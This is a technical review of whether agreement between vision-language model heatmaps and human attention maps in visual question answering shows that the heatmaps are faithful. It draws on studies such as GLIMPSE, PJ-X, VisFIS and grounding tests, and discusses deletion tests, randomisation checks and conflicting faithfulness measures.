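Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information flows through the network. TMME, an earlier method that *GLIMPSE* builds on, combines attention with gradients and sums the results across layers.

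Rank correlation and NSS can differ considerably. Raw attention has almost no rank correlation with the human maps, yet it is about half a standard deviation above average at the places people sharpened most. This is possible because rank correlation counts every cell, while NSS ignores how the heatmap orders the remaining 95% of locations. NSS is arguably the better measure of whether a model found the key evidence.

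*GLIMPSE* uses its result to dispute an earlier paper, *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* The earlier paper reports rank correlations of −0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision on VQA-HAT, and concludes that such models can focus on very different regions from people. It produces its heatmaps by optimising a sparse, smooth mask over the pixels that most affect the answer. *GLIMPSE* suggests that the negative scores may be an artefact of rewarding sparse heatmaps, and argues that large vision-language models "aren't intrinsically misaligned" with people. It acknowledges that the two papers tested different models and perhaps different parts of VQA-HAT.

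The table supports *GLIMPSE* on the narrower point that the choice of heatmap method matters a great deal, since the score for a single model ranges from −0.153 to 0.250. But this range makes it harder to conclude anything about the model. Somebody who had used only Grad-CAM would have reported 0.020 and concluded that Qwen hardly looks where people do. Preferring 0.250 requires a reason other than the score itself to think the *GLIMPSE* heatmap is more accurate. The deletion and insertion tests provide some reason, since the *GLIMPSE* heatmap also beat the other five on those.

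The score also depends on the explanation method's settings. The paper reports the configuration with the best quantitative results, and removing the extra weight on later layers changes the rank correlation from 0.250 to −0.167. If researchers choose settings partly because they raise agreement with people, a high score is weaker evidence that the model agrees with people.

The new score of 0.250 is also almost identical to the 0.249 that SAN-2 reached in 2016. The comparison is loose, because *GLIMPSE* averages several people's maps and uses only open-ended questions. Its table has no human or saliency row, so readers cannot judge how far the score is from the level of agreement between people, or whether a map that ignores the question would score higher. Still, Qwen-VL 2.5 is far more capable than SAN-2, so anyone who reads the score as a measure of how well a model finds the evidence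 has to explain why the two scores are so close.

Researchers continued to compare heatmaps with human attention in 2026, though not always by rank correlation. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* reports its scores as a share of the agreement between people, so readers can see how close the scores come to that ceiling. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) compares risk heatmaps from GPT-4o with averaged human gaze on 33 images, using Pearson's correlation and three other measures. *HumanVQA* compares heatmaps with gaze maps from three to five people per item, but measures how spread out each map is rather than how much the maps overlap.

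*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) partly addresses the problem posed by the Judd row by comparing two models, Qwen and Gemma, with people who either searched images for a target or viewed them freely. Gemma's predictions for the search task had a correlation of 0.63 with where people looked while searching, but only 0.07 with where they looked during free viewing. Its free-viewing predictions correlated at 0.13 with free viewing and at about zero with search. The images were the same in both conditions, so a general preference for the centre or for eye-catching objects cannot by itself explain why the predictions matched one goal better than the other. The paper also builds maps from the models' attention weights to test whether this match is part of how they process the image. A similar check for VQA would score each heatmap against human maps for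 a different question about the same picture.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) computes Spearman's coefficient between heatmaps and the labelled defects on semiconductor wafers, with 594 samples for each of four model families. The mean is 0.318 for the small vision transformer family and between 0.015 and 0.042 for the other three. The paper treats the correlation only as a measure of spatial alignment with the labelled defects, and explicitly not as a measure of faithfulness. Li and colleagues, by contrast, take a higher score to mean that a model looks at the appropriate regions when it decides.

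## The case that agreement shows only that a heatmap looks sensible

Computing the rank correlation requires only a heatmap and a human attention map, not the model itself. A researcher could swap in a heatmap from a different network, or draw one by hand, and still get a score. On this view, the score measures plausibility, and it is evidence about the model only if there is separate reason to believe that the heatmap is faithful.

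### Four cases

A model either uses the evidence people marked or uses something else, and its heatmap either shows what the model used or doesn't.

| | Heatmap shows what the model used | Heatmap shows something else |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the evidence people marked | High score | Usually a low score |
| Model uses other evidence | Low score | High score if the heatmap covers what people would mark anyway |

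Suppose a model answers "yellow" from the word "banana" alone, and the heatmap method tends to highlight the largest object in any picture. If that object is the banana, the heatmap and the human map will both cover it, and the score will be high. The same score could come from a model that uses the banana in the picture and a heatmap that shows it.

A low score is just as ambiguous. The model may rely on the wrong evidence, like the hypothetical tumour detector that had learned to detect a small cross, or it may use the right evidence while the heatmap misrepresents it.

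How much a high score tells us depends on how far we already trust the heatmap. Let $f$ be the probability that the heatmap is faithful, and $h$ the probability that an unfaithful one scores high whatever the model does. Assume, for simplicity, that a faithful heatmap scores high exactly when the model uses the marked evidence. A high score is then more likely for a model that uses this evidence than for one that doesn't, by a factor of

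$$\frac{f + (1-f)h}{(1-f)h} = 1 + \frac{f}{(1-f)h}$$

The factor is 19, which is strong evidence, when $f = 0.9$ and $h = 0.5$, but only 1.3 when $f = 0.2$ and $h = 0.8$. We can't tell from the score alone which case applies.

Jacovi and Goldberg, who drew the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, argue that faithfulness should be evaluated without human judgement. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because they would not need the explanation if they already understood the model. The same objection applies to reference maps that people make in advance.

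### A network that only imitates people

*Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (Qiao, Dong and Xu, 2017) trained a network to reproduce the VQA-HAT maps. The Human Attention Network (HAN) takes a picture and a question and, without answering the question, produces three rough attention maps on a 14×14 grid. A recurrent network then merges these into one map, and training reduced the squared difference between that map and a worker's map.

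HAN scored 0.668 on the VQA-HAT validation set, with a standard error of 0.001. Another person's map scores 0.623, and the best attention map that Das and colleagues tested scores 0.264. But HAN's output does not explain any model's answers. If someone presented it as the "explanation" for a VQA model's answers, it would still score 0.668 however the model reached them, even if the model never received the picture.

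HAN can score above the human ceiling because a network trained to minimise squared error learns something close to the average of the maps people would make, and that average agrees with one person better than a second person does. As a rough guide, suppose that each person's map is a shared pattern plus independent noise. If two people's maps correlate at $r$, the shared pattern correlates with each of them at $\sqrt{r}$. For $r = 0.623$ this gives 0.79, so HAN can beat the human score and still fall well short of predicting the shared pattern perfectly.

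Two details of the paper call for caution, though neither changes the result much. Qiao and colleagues chose three rough maps because that number scored best on the validation set. This choice favours HAN slightly, but the version with two maps, which scored 0.656, also beat the human score. Their printed formula for the score is not Spearman's, since it divides by 182 where a 196-cell grid requires 7,529,340. It is probably a misprint, because it would give values far below −1 when applied to ranks, and their description in words matches the usual procedure.

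HAN proves that a heatmap can score highly without explaining any model, but not that ordinary heatmap methods get their scores this way. Qiao and colleagues used HAN's maps as training targets for the attention of a VQA model, whose accuracy rose from 61.84% to 61.99%. They did not offer the maps as explanations.

### One model with two maps

Park and colleagues, who collected VQA-X, also built PJ-X ("pointing and justification"), a model that produces two attention maps for the same answer. The answering part places weights on a 14×14 grid, uses them to combine the image features, and predicts an answer. The explaining part then computes new weights from the picture, the question and the answer, and uses them to write a justification such as "because there are waves and foam". Neither part was trained on human maps, and the explaining part learned where to point only through the written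 justifications.

Park and colleagues scored both maps on VQA-X, VQA-HAT and ACT-X. ACT-X is a companion dataset in which annotators outlined the evidence for what a person in a photograph is doing, such as mowing a lawn. All standard errors are below 0.005.

| Map | VQA-X | ACT-X | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single random point | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| Answering map | 0.2211 | 0.0104 | 0.2234 |
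| Explanation map | 0.3423 | 0.3933 | 0.3964 |

They conclude that learning to write explanations improves the model's visual pointing, and they treat this as a reason to combine text and pointing. A second measure, the earth mover's distance, ranks the two maps the same way. Their conclusion is fair, since they set out to build a system that justifies its answers after the fact.

The explanation map's agreement with people does not show how the model got its answers. The model computes this map after answering, so the map cannot have influenced the answer. The answering map, which did influence it, scores lower on all three datasets. On ACT-X, the weights the model used to recognise activities barely agree with people, but somebody who saw only the explanation map's score of 0.3933 would probably conclude that the model recognises activities from the evidence people point to.

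Part of the gap has innocent explanations. The explaining part, like the annotators, receives the answer before it places its weights, but the answering part does not. The near-zero score on ACT-X also doesn't prove that the model failed to use the relevant evidence. Each cell in a late layer of a deep network carries information from a large area of the photograph, so the model can weight a cell some distance from the lawnmower and still use information about it. Even so, anyone who picked the map that agreed better with people would pick the one that played no part in the answer.

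### Heatmaps for LLaVA and the question of sign

In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues report an apparently sharper conflict. Their heatmaps do very well on faithfulness tests but correlate negatively with the VQA-HAT maps.

Xing and colleagues extend *iGOS++* (2020), which searches for the image mask that most changes the network's output. Models such as LLaVA answer in whole sentences, and they could predict many of the words without the picture. The researchers therefore compare the probability of each piece of text given the sharp image with its probability given a fully blurred one. They keep only the pieces that clearly depend on the image and search for the mask that affects those most.

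On MMVP, a benchmark built from pairs of images that a widely used image encoder fails to tell apart, their heatmaps for LLaVA-1.5 had a deletion score of 0.366 (lower is better) and an insertion score of 0.811 (higher is better). Grad-CAM scored 0.679 and 0.441. Their method also came first on the other three datasets and for the other two models. But it searches for masks that do well at deletion and insertion, which partly explains these results.

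Xing and colleagues do not see the rank correlations of about −0.20 on VQA-HAT as a problem. They call the model's attention "an objective fact which does not need to be aligned with human attention".

Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that reasonably faithful heatmaps tend to rank the regions people sharpened below the rest of the picture. The printed equations give a reason to check the sign first. Let $I$ be the image, $\tilde I$ its blurred copy and $M$ the mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The masked image is

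$$\Phi(I, \tilde I, M) = I \odot M + \tilde I \odot (1 - M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel stays sharp where $M$ is 1 and becomes blurred where $M$ is 0. Write $s(M)$ for the log-probability of the selected text given this masked image. The method looks for the mask that minimises

$$s(M) - s(1-M) + g(M)$$

The first term is small only if the mask blurs the pixels the answer depends on, so $M$ must be close to 0 there. The second term rewards masks for which keeping only those pixels sharp makes the answer likely again. The penalty $g(M)$ discourages blurring more of the image than necessary, which keeps $M$ close to 1 elsewhere.

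The important pixels therefore have the lowest values of $M$, although the paper calls $M$ the heatmap. Comparing it with a human map requires using $1 - M$ instead. Reversing the pixel ranking in one map flips the sign of Spearman's coefficient, so if Xing and colleagues ranked $M$ itself, the correct figures would be about +0.201 and +0.195.

They do not state in their appendix which version they ranked. The instructions for the released code cover how to produce the heatmaps but not how to score them against human maps. The other evidence is mixed.

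The appendix also reports the overlap between the heatmaps and the human maps, as a share of the area they jointly cover, and it is only about 0.01. This suggests that the order was right, at least for that measure. If both maps run from 0 to 1 and $M$ is close to 1 nearly everywhere, its overlap with a human map should roughly equal the average value of the human map. For a worker who fully sharpened a quarter of the picture, that would be about 0.25. (The low overlap is weak evidence of disagreement, though. A heatmap that covers 1% of the picture and lies entirely inside the sharpened quarter would still overlap by only 0.04.)

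A later test makes a negative correlation harder to believe. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, applied the same method to LLaVA-1.5 as it captioned photographs. For words that name an object, the highest point of the heatmap fell inside the object's bounding box 66% of the time and inside its exact outline 56%. If the heatmap's ten highest cells matched the human map's ten highest on a 14×14 grid, the other 186 cells would have to correlate at about −0.40 for the overall correlation to be −0.20. That is possible, because small, arbitrary differences determine the order of the background cells in a sparse mask, but such a negative correlation among them would need some systematic cause.

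The sign is therefore unsettled, so for now this result adds little to the case. If the sign is positive, the heatmaps agree with people about as well as ALBEF's, which scored 0.205, and there is no conflict to explain.

### When agreement and faithfulness go together

The results for Qwen in *GLIMPSE* count against a strong version of the argument, that agreement has no bearing on faithfulness. Ranking the six heatmap methods by their rank correlation with human attention gives almost the same order as ranking them by deletion or insertion over the first 30% of patches. Spearman's coefficient between agreement and each measure is 0.89 for deletion and 0.94 for insertion.

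The table of four cases shows why this can happen. Qwen probably uses much of the evidence people marked, as the deletion test with human maps suggested. For such a model, a more faithful heatmap should also agree better with people. But for the hypothetical tumour detector, the heatmaps that misrepresented the model would score best. Agreement can therefore help researchers choose between heatmap methods once they know that the model uses the marked evidence, but that is usually what they want to find out.

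### Randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for heatmaps that look sensible but have little to do with the model. The test is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and see whether the heatmap changes. In a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. If a method gives nearly the same heatmap for a trained network and a random one, its heatmaps cannot show much of what the network learned.

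Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several ways: all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, and in a single layer with the others left alone. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a companion test in which the same network is trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, among other measures, to compare the heatmaps before and after each change. A high correlation is a bad sign here, because it means that the heatmap barely responded.

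According to the review, guided backpropagation is one of the methods that failed. This casts doubt on its score of 0.292 for the VQA model without attention, which was higher than those of occlusion and Grad-CAM. If the heatmaps depend little on what the network learned, much of the 0.292 must come from the photograph, perhaps from the outlines of prominent objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) cites a related warning from Adebayo and colleagues that an edge detector's output can look like a coherent explanation even though it is unrelated to the model's decision.

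*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. Its experiments used images containing more than one object, with one network trained to predict the shape and another to predict the digit. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that mattered for the task, and its heatmaps looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation's failure in the original tests is therefore a reason to be suspicious of the 0.292 score, but it doesn't prove that the heatmaps were uninformative.

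Passing the randomisation test doesn't prove much either, because a heatmap can depend heavily on a model's weights and still be a poor account of how the model uses them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports low correlations between its own model's heatmaps before and after randomisation, and takes them to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but they show only that the heatmaps depend on the weights.

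### Faults in deletion tests

If agreement with people can't establish faithfulness, an alternative is to remove the highlighted regions and see whether the model's confidence falls. This deletion test involves the model, but the researcher must choose what to put in place of the removed regions, and the result can depend on that choice.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared heatmap methods on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. They removed image patches in four ways. Three paint over the patch, and the fourth, attention masking, leaves it out of the transformer's computation. The table gives the deletion scores for a random removal order and for the two best methods (lower is better).

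| How patches were removed | Random order | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best method does barely better than a random order, and HiResCAM (0.358) does slightly worse. The black that Poolpol and colleagues used lies far outside the range of values in real scans. They think such unnatural patches disturb the model wherever they are placed, which hides the differences between methods. With attention masking, the gap between the best methods and a random order is about 20 times as large.

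They conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. Their table supports a milder conclusion, because the same two methods lead in all four rows and only swap places. They also tested only one classifier, which was right 57% of the time.

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found less sensitivity to the choice of replacement. They tested ten methods on four kinds of image classifier, normally with black patches, and the trends stayed the same with blur, noise or other replacements.

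Differences in procedure can change the scores even when the model, benchmark and heatmap method stay the same. Xing and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.366 and an insertion score of 0.811 for their heatmaps of LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP. For the same combination, Chen and colleagues report 0.770 for deletion and 0.772 for insertion. The gap between insertion and deletion, which shows how much the order of the pixels matters, falls from 0.445 to 0.002. In the later comparison, the method also scores about the same as LLaVA-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM.

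Much of the difference probably comes from what each group measured. Xing and colleagues kept only the 35% of MMVP questions for which the models' answers clearly depended on the image, and rescaled the scores so that the sharp image scored 1 and the blurred one 0. Chen and colleagues scored the whole answer, including words the model could predict from the rest of the sentence. But when they counted only the words most affected by hiding the image, the gap was still just 0.004.

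Elisha and colleagues also point out that ordinary deletion tests track the score of a single answer, whereas people often want to know why the model chose one answer over another. Removing a dog's head may lower the probability of both "husky" and "shih-tzu", so the drop does little to explain why the model preferred "husky". Elisha and colleagues propose tracking the gap between the two probabilities as they remove regions of the image.

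These faults make faithfulness hard to measure, but agreement with people still does not measure it. A researcher who distrusts a deletion test has reason to remove patches another way, or to rerun the test on answers that depend on the image.

### What a user may need

Another reply is that a heatmap doesn't always need to be faithful to the model. Elisha and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a heatmap by the question its user is asking. A map that highlights what a person would highlight may work well for someone who wants to find the evidence for an answer and doesn't care how the model reached it.

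Park and colleagues provide some evidence that such maps are useful. They asked people to guess whether a model had answered a question about a picture correctly. Participants saw the picture, the question, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the model's answer, and the model was right half the time. On VQA-X, participants guessed correctly 57.5% of the time without an explanation, 61.5% with text from a version of the model that had no explanation map, and 70.0% with text and a map from the full model, PJ-X. On ACT-X, the figures were 51.5%, 76.5% and 80.5%. The map may not account for all of the final increase, because the full model also writes better text.

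The participants could use these explanations because PJ-X bases them on its own answer, even when that answer is wrong. When it mistook an activity for vacuuming, it pointed to an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner and wrote a justification to match. Users can therefore tell that something has gone wrong when an explanation fits badly with the correct answer.

That warning would disappear if researchers trained explanations to look right every time. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) make this objection in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*. People normally take a plausible explanation as a sign that the decision is correct, so a system tuned for plausibility regardless of correctness invites misplaced trust. HAN's maps would be an extreme example. They match human attention better than PJ-X's do, but they would look the same whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

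## The case for measuring agreement and faithfulness together

HAN, a network trained only to imitate human attention maps, produces maps that match people's very closely but don't explain any model. On a middle view, agreement with people proves little by itself, but it is still worth measuring because it becomes informative about a model once the researcher has shown that the heatmap is faithful.

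Researchers also need to measure both qualities on the same examples. Suppose half of a method's heatmaps agree well with people and half are faithful. The two averages would look the same whether these were the same heatmaps or entirely different ones. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports agreement with annotations and faithfulness as complementary measures. But separate averages don't show which faithful heatmaps agree poorly with people because the model, like the hypothetical tumour detector, used other evidence.

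### How VisFIS measures the two qualities

Ying and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets: CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects; GQA-101k, a reduced version of GQA; and VQA-HAT. Their main model was UpDn, which uses attention, and they also tested LXMERT, a transformer, on CLEVR-XAI.

Both models receive the image as a list of boxes that an object detector has drawn, with a vector of numbers describing each box. There are 15 boxes per image in CLEVR-XAI and 36 in the other datasets. An explanation gives each box one importance value. To turn a VQA-HAT map into the same form, Ying and colleagues compute

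$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the map's average values inside and outside box $k$. A box scores above 0.5 if the worker sharpened it more than the rest of the picture. Plausibility is Spearman's coefficient between the human and model values. It is computed over boxes instead of 196 cells, so the numbers aren't comparable with those of Das and colleagues.

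They measure faithfulness in two ways. Let $p$ be the probability of the model's original answer, and let "top" mean the boxes that the explanation ranks highest:

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{all boxes}) - p(\text{top boxes only})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{all boxes}) - p(\text{top boxes hidden})$$

Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are good. If a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90 with all boxes, 0.88 with only the top boxes and 0.30 with the top boxes removed, sufficiency is 0.02 and comprehensiveness is 0.60. Ying and colleagues average each measure over the top 10%, 25% and 50% of boxes.

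Ying and colleagues also chose the explanation method by its faithfulness. They compared 13 variants on UpDn models trained with randomly hidden boxes, which reduces the problem of unnatural inputs in deletion tests. For CLEVR-XAI and VQA-HAT they picked "keep one in", which hides every box except one and records the effect on the output. For GQA they picked "leave one out", which hides one box at a time. The choice was close to arbitrary on VQA-HAT, where keep-one-in had a sufficiency of −3.5 points and leave-one-out −2.5, each with a margin of about 7.

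### When plausibility goes with correct answers

Averaged over whole models, plausibility was weakly related to accuracy. Across the UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation was 0.14, with a margin of 0.19.

Ying and colleagues then sorted about four million individual predictions into three groups by the faithfulness of their explanations. In the most faithful group, keeping only the top boxes lowered the probability by less than one percentage point, or hiding them lowered it by at least 40, depending on the measure. Within this group, a prediction had about a 90% chance of being correct if its explanation agreed perfectly with people, and about a 12.5% chance if its explanation was among the least plausible. In the least faithful group, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

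In one of their examples, the model wrongly answered "hot dog" to the question "What type of food is this?" Its explanation agreed well with the human one but was unfaithful. In another, the model correctly answered "yellow" to "What color are the cat's eyes?", but its explanation was unfaithful and did not agree well with the human one.

The 90% and 12.5% figures are the ends of a fitted curve, at correlations of 1 and −1, and most explanations fall between them. A logistic curve through those two points gives about a 63% chance of a correct answer at a plausibility of 0.2 and 72% at 0.4. This difference is still useful, but it is much smaller than the gap between 90% and 12.5%. The pattern also appeared on the other two datasets and with LXMERT, though it was weaker in some settings.

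Ying and colleagues suggest that correct predictions come from reasoning that resembles human reasoning, and that faithful explanations reveal this. They note that the trend need not be causal. For example, easy questions might produce both correct answers and faithful, plausible explanations.

The faithfulness groups help explain why the correlation across models was so weak. Ying and colleagues found that among models with low average plausibility, 51% of the least plausible explanations were also in the worst group for sufficiency, compared with 24% among models with high average plausibility. A model's low average plausibility may therefore come partly from heatmaps that misrepresent the model, which can still answer correctly.

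The paper's training method, also called VisFIS, rewards a model for answering correctly from the boxes people marked, being unsure without them, ignoring changes elsewhere, and giving explanations that match the human ones. Ying and colleagues report that it raised UpDn's accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 71.4% to 72.8%, and from 36.8% to 43.8% on a test set with a different mix of questions. Average plausibility fell from 0.288 to 0.227, so comparing the two models by agreement alone would have favored the less accurate one.

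### Predicting accuracy on shifted data

If these measures show whether a model reasons well, they should help predict its accuracy on shifted data, where the usual associations between questions and answers have changed. To create shifted test sets, Ying and colleagues grouped questions by their first few words. They put 80% of each group in one set and 20% in the other, choosing at random which set got the larger share.

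They then trained many versions of each model and tried to predict shifted accuracy from measurements on ordinary data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual shifted accuracy for held-out models. The last three rows each add something to ordinary accuracy.

| Information used | UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | UpDn, VQA-HAT | UpDn, GQA-101k | LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy alone | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.898 |
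| Plus plausibility and faithfulness | 0.861 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| Plus three "right reason" measures | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.875 | 0.859 |
| Plus the model's average confidence | 0.907 | 0.866 | 0.876 | 0.858 |

The "right reason" measures are the model's accuracy when given only the marked boxes, its confidence when given only the unmarked ones, and how stable its answer is when unmarked boxes change. Neither these nor the explanation measures helped predict how models generalise, except for a small gain on GQA-101k. Ying and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend the "right reason" measures for this purpose.

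This result seriously challenges the middle view because it suggests that measuring both qualities adds little information beyond ordinary accuracy. But the predictions used one average per model for each measure, which doesn't show whether a model's plausible explanations were also its faithful ones. That overlap is what mattered for individual predictions.

### Changing what the model sees

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, combine the two qualities in a single test that needs no heatmap. They use GQA, which lists the relevant objects for most questions, and run the model three times on each question:

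1. Give the model every detected object and record its answer, $a_{\text{all}}$.
2. Give it only the relevant objects and record $a_{\text{rel}}$.
3. Give it only the irrelevant objects and record $a_{\text{irrel}}$.

The question counts as well grounded if

$$a_{\text{all}} = a_{\text{rel}} \quad\text{and}\quad a_{\text{all}} \neq a_{\text{irrel}}$$

In an invented example, a photograph shows a yellow banana beside a white bowl on a blue napkin, and the question is "What color is the banana?"

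| Model | Everything | Banana only | Bowl and napkin only | Well grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yellow | yellow | blue | Yes |
| B | yellow | yellow | yellow | No |
| C | yellow | green | blue | No |
| D | green | green | blue | Yes |

Model B probably bases its answer on the word "banana". Model C's answer depends on the bowl or the napkin. Model D's answer is wrong but well grounded, because it depends on the banana.

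The second and third runs resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, except that people's annotations, not a heatmap, determine which objects to keep or hide. Reich and colleagues require both conditions to hold for the same question. When they examined UpDn with the two measures separately, many questions with good sufficiency had poor comprehensiveness. A model that ignores the image produces this pattern because its answer stays the same whatever the researcher hides.

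The table gives their results for some of the models. OSCAR+ is a transformer pretrained on images and text, and VLR is a symbolic system that looks up answers in a description of the scene. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Well-grounded questions | Share of correct answers that were badly grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 55.5% | 25.4% | 73% |
| UpDn with VisFIS training | 57.1% | 32.6% | 66% |
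| UpDn with OSCAR+'s image features | 65.2% | 33.2% | 63% |
| OSCAR+ | 70.5% | 26.4% | 71% |
| VLR | 57.3% | 36.2% | 57% |

OSCAR+ is the most accurate model, but it has barely more well-grounded questions than plain UpDn. When given only irrelevant objects, it still answered about 50% of questions correctly.

The test probably overstates bad grounding. If a model relies on the right object and guesses at random without it, it will repeat its original answer to a yes/no question about half the time, and the test will then count the question as badly grounded. Reich and colleagues also point out that the annotations for a question about a football player's jersey may list only that player, leaving teammates in the same jersey among the "irrelevant" objects.

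They also checked how well three kinds of explanation for UpDn ranked the relevant objects at the top. Attention weights scored 60.9% on well-grounded questions and 26.6% on the rest, leave-one-out scored 29.8% and 16.0%, and Grad-CAM scored 10.4% and 8.5%. Agreement with the annotations is therefore quite informative about whether this model used the relevant objects when the heatmap comes from attention weights, but barely informative when it comes from Grad-CAM. This supports the middle view, that the value of agreement depends on the heatmap method.

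### Whether shifted tests require grounding

On GQA-101k, Reich and colleagues found that grounding mattered more on shifted data. UpDn's accuracy on ordinary data was about 57% for well-grounded questions and 53% for the others, compared with 44% and 30% on shifted data.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, set out what a good shifted test should require. A correct answer should imply both good grounding and correct reasoning:

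$$\text{correct answer} \rightarrow \text{grounding} \wedge \text{reasoning}$$

If a test lets a model answer correctly only when its grounding is good, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions it grounds well. But better grounding may not raise accuracy, because the model may still reason badly about the right object.

They checked four shifted tests, two of them built with the method of Ying and colleagues, and none came close to this standard. Between 64% and 78% of the correct answers were badly grounded. On the shifted version of VQA-HAT, UpDn got 34% of the questions right with bad grounding and 12% with good grounding. Models that use the relevant objects gain little advantage on a test that can be passed without them, which may be why the measures in *VisFIS* did not help to predict shifted accuracy.

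Reich and Schultz therefore built a stricter test, GQA-AUG. They took questions whose answer is the name of an object, such as "cat", and kept the question the same but changed the image data so that the correct answer became "dog" or "bird". UpDn's accuracy was 40.1% with the original image data and 16.3% with the changed data. Retraining UpDn on image data that always described the relevant objects accurately raised its accuracy to 64.4% with the changed data, but only to 41.7% with the original data.

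They report results for nine models, counting retrained versions separately. Across these models, accuracy on the changed questions has a Spearman correlation of −0.15 with accuracy on the original questions and 0.95 with the share of original questions that were well grounded. This is the reverse of what Ying and colleagues found, and it suggests that grounding predicts performance when the test depends on it. But nine models is a small sample, and most of the pattern comes from the gap between ordinary and retrained versions. The models also received written descriptions of objects, converted into numbers, instead of features from the photographs.

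### Explanation alignment

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan use agreement more directly. For each image, they compare a model's heatmap with a region that people would consider important. One measure is the overlap between the region and the strongest parts of the heatmap. The other, the pointing game, records whether the heatmap's highest point falls inside the region. They average the results over a dataset and treat the average as a measure of how often the model decides for the right reasons.

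In one experiment, they added a coloured square to pictures of handwritten digits and trained one network with colours that always matched the digit and another with random colours. Both networks were at least 98% accurate on pictures with matching colours, but the heatmap's highest point fell on the digit in 69.9% of cases for the network trained with random colours and 4.8% for the other. They found a similar contrast between two networks that detected smiles. One had learned from photographs in which hair colour nearly always indicated whether the person was smiling. It was 93.6% accurate on similar photographs, but the highest point of its heatmaps was never on the mouth.

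Bang and colleagues acknowledge that heatmaps can be misleading, but they assume that the heatmap method's mistakes average out over many images. However, averaging does not remove systematic mistakes.

Both experiments included independent evidence of what the networks used. The accuracy of the network that relied on the square fell to 46.1% when the colours were random. The smile detector's accuracy fell to 66.2% on photographs in which smiling was not linked to hair colour. These checks serve the same purpose as a faithfulness test in the middle view, and they make the conclusions credible.

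The larger study, of 195 image classifiers, had no such check. Average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with a simple gradient method and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Even with a single method, scores were not comparable between convolutional networks and transformers, because the gradient heatmaps of transformers are blocky. The study also found no correlation between agreement and how well a model transferred to another image dataset.

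### Measures of faithfulness disagree

The main difficulty for the middle view is that researchers have no settled way to show that a heatmap is faithful. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

Their example has four features, which could be four regions of an image. The model's score is 20 when all four are present. Hiding only the first feature lowers the score by 12, only the second by 3, only the third by 2, and only the fourth by 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features that each explanation ranks highest. Infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's importance value and the drop in score when that feature alone is hidden.

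| Importance values for features 1–4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The one in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of hiding any single feature, but keeping only its two highest-ranked features gives a score of just 1. This can happen because the features work in combination, as objects in a picture often do.

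Ying and colleagues found the same problem in trained models. Training UpDn to answer from the marked boxes alone improved the sufficiency of its explanations from 34.7 to −6.7 but worsened their comprehensiveness from 47.6 to 26.5. Most of their models showed a similar trade-off.

Other work suggests that the disagreement is limited to some measures. *DocXEval* (2026) compares measures on models that answer questions about documents and finds that five of them rank explanation methods similarly, while two others agree with none of the rest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

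Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement arises because explanations do not specify what highlighting a region means. It could mean that the answer depends on the region, or that the region is enough to support the answer. A researcher should choose the measure that fits the intended meaning and justify the choice.

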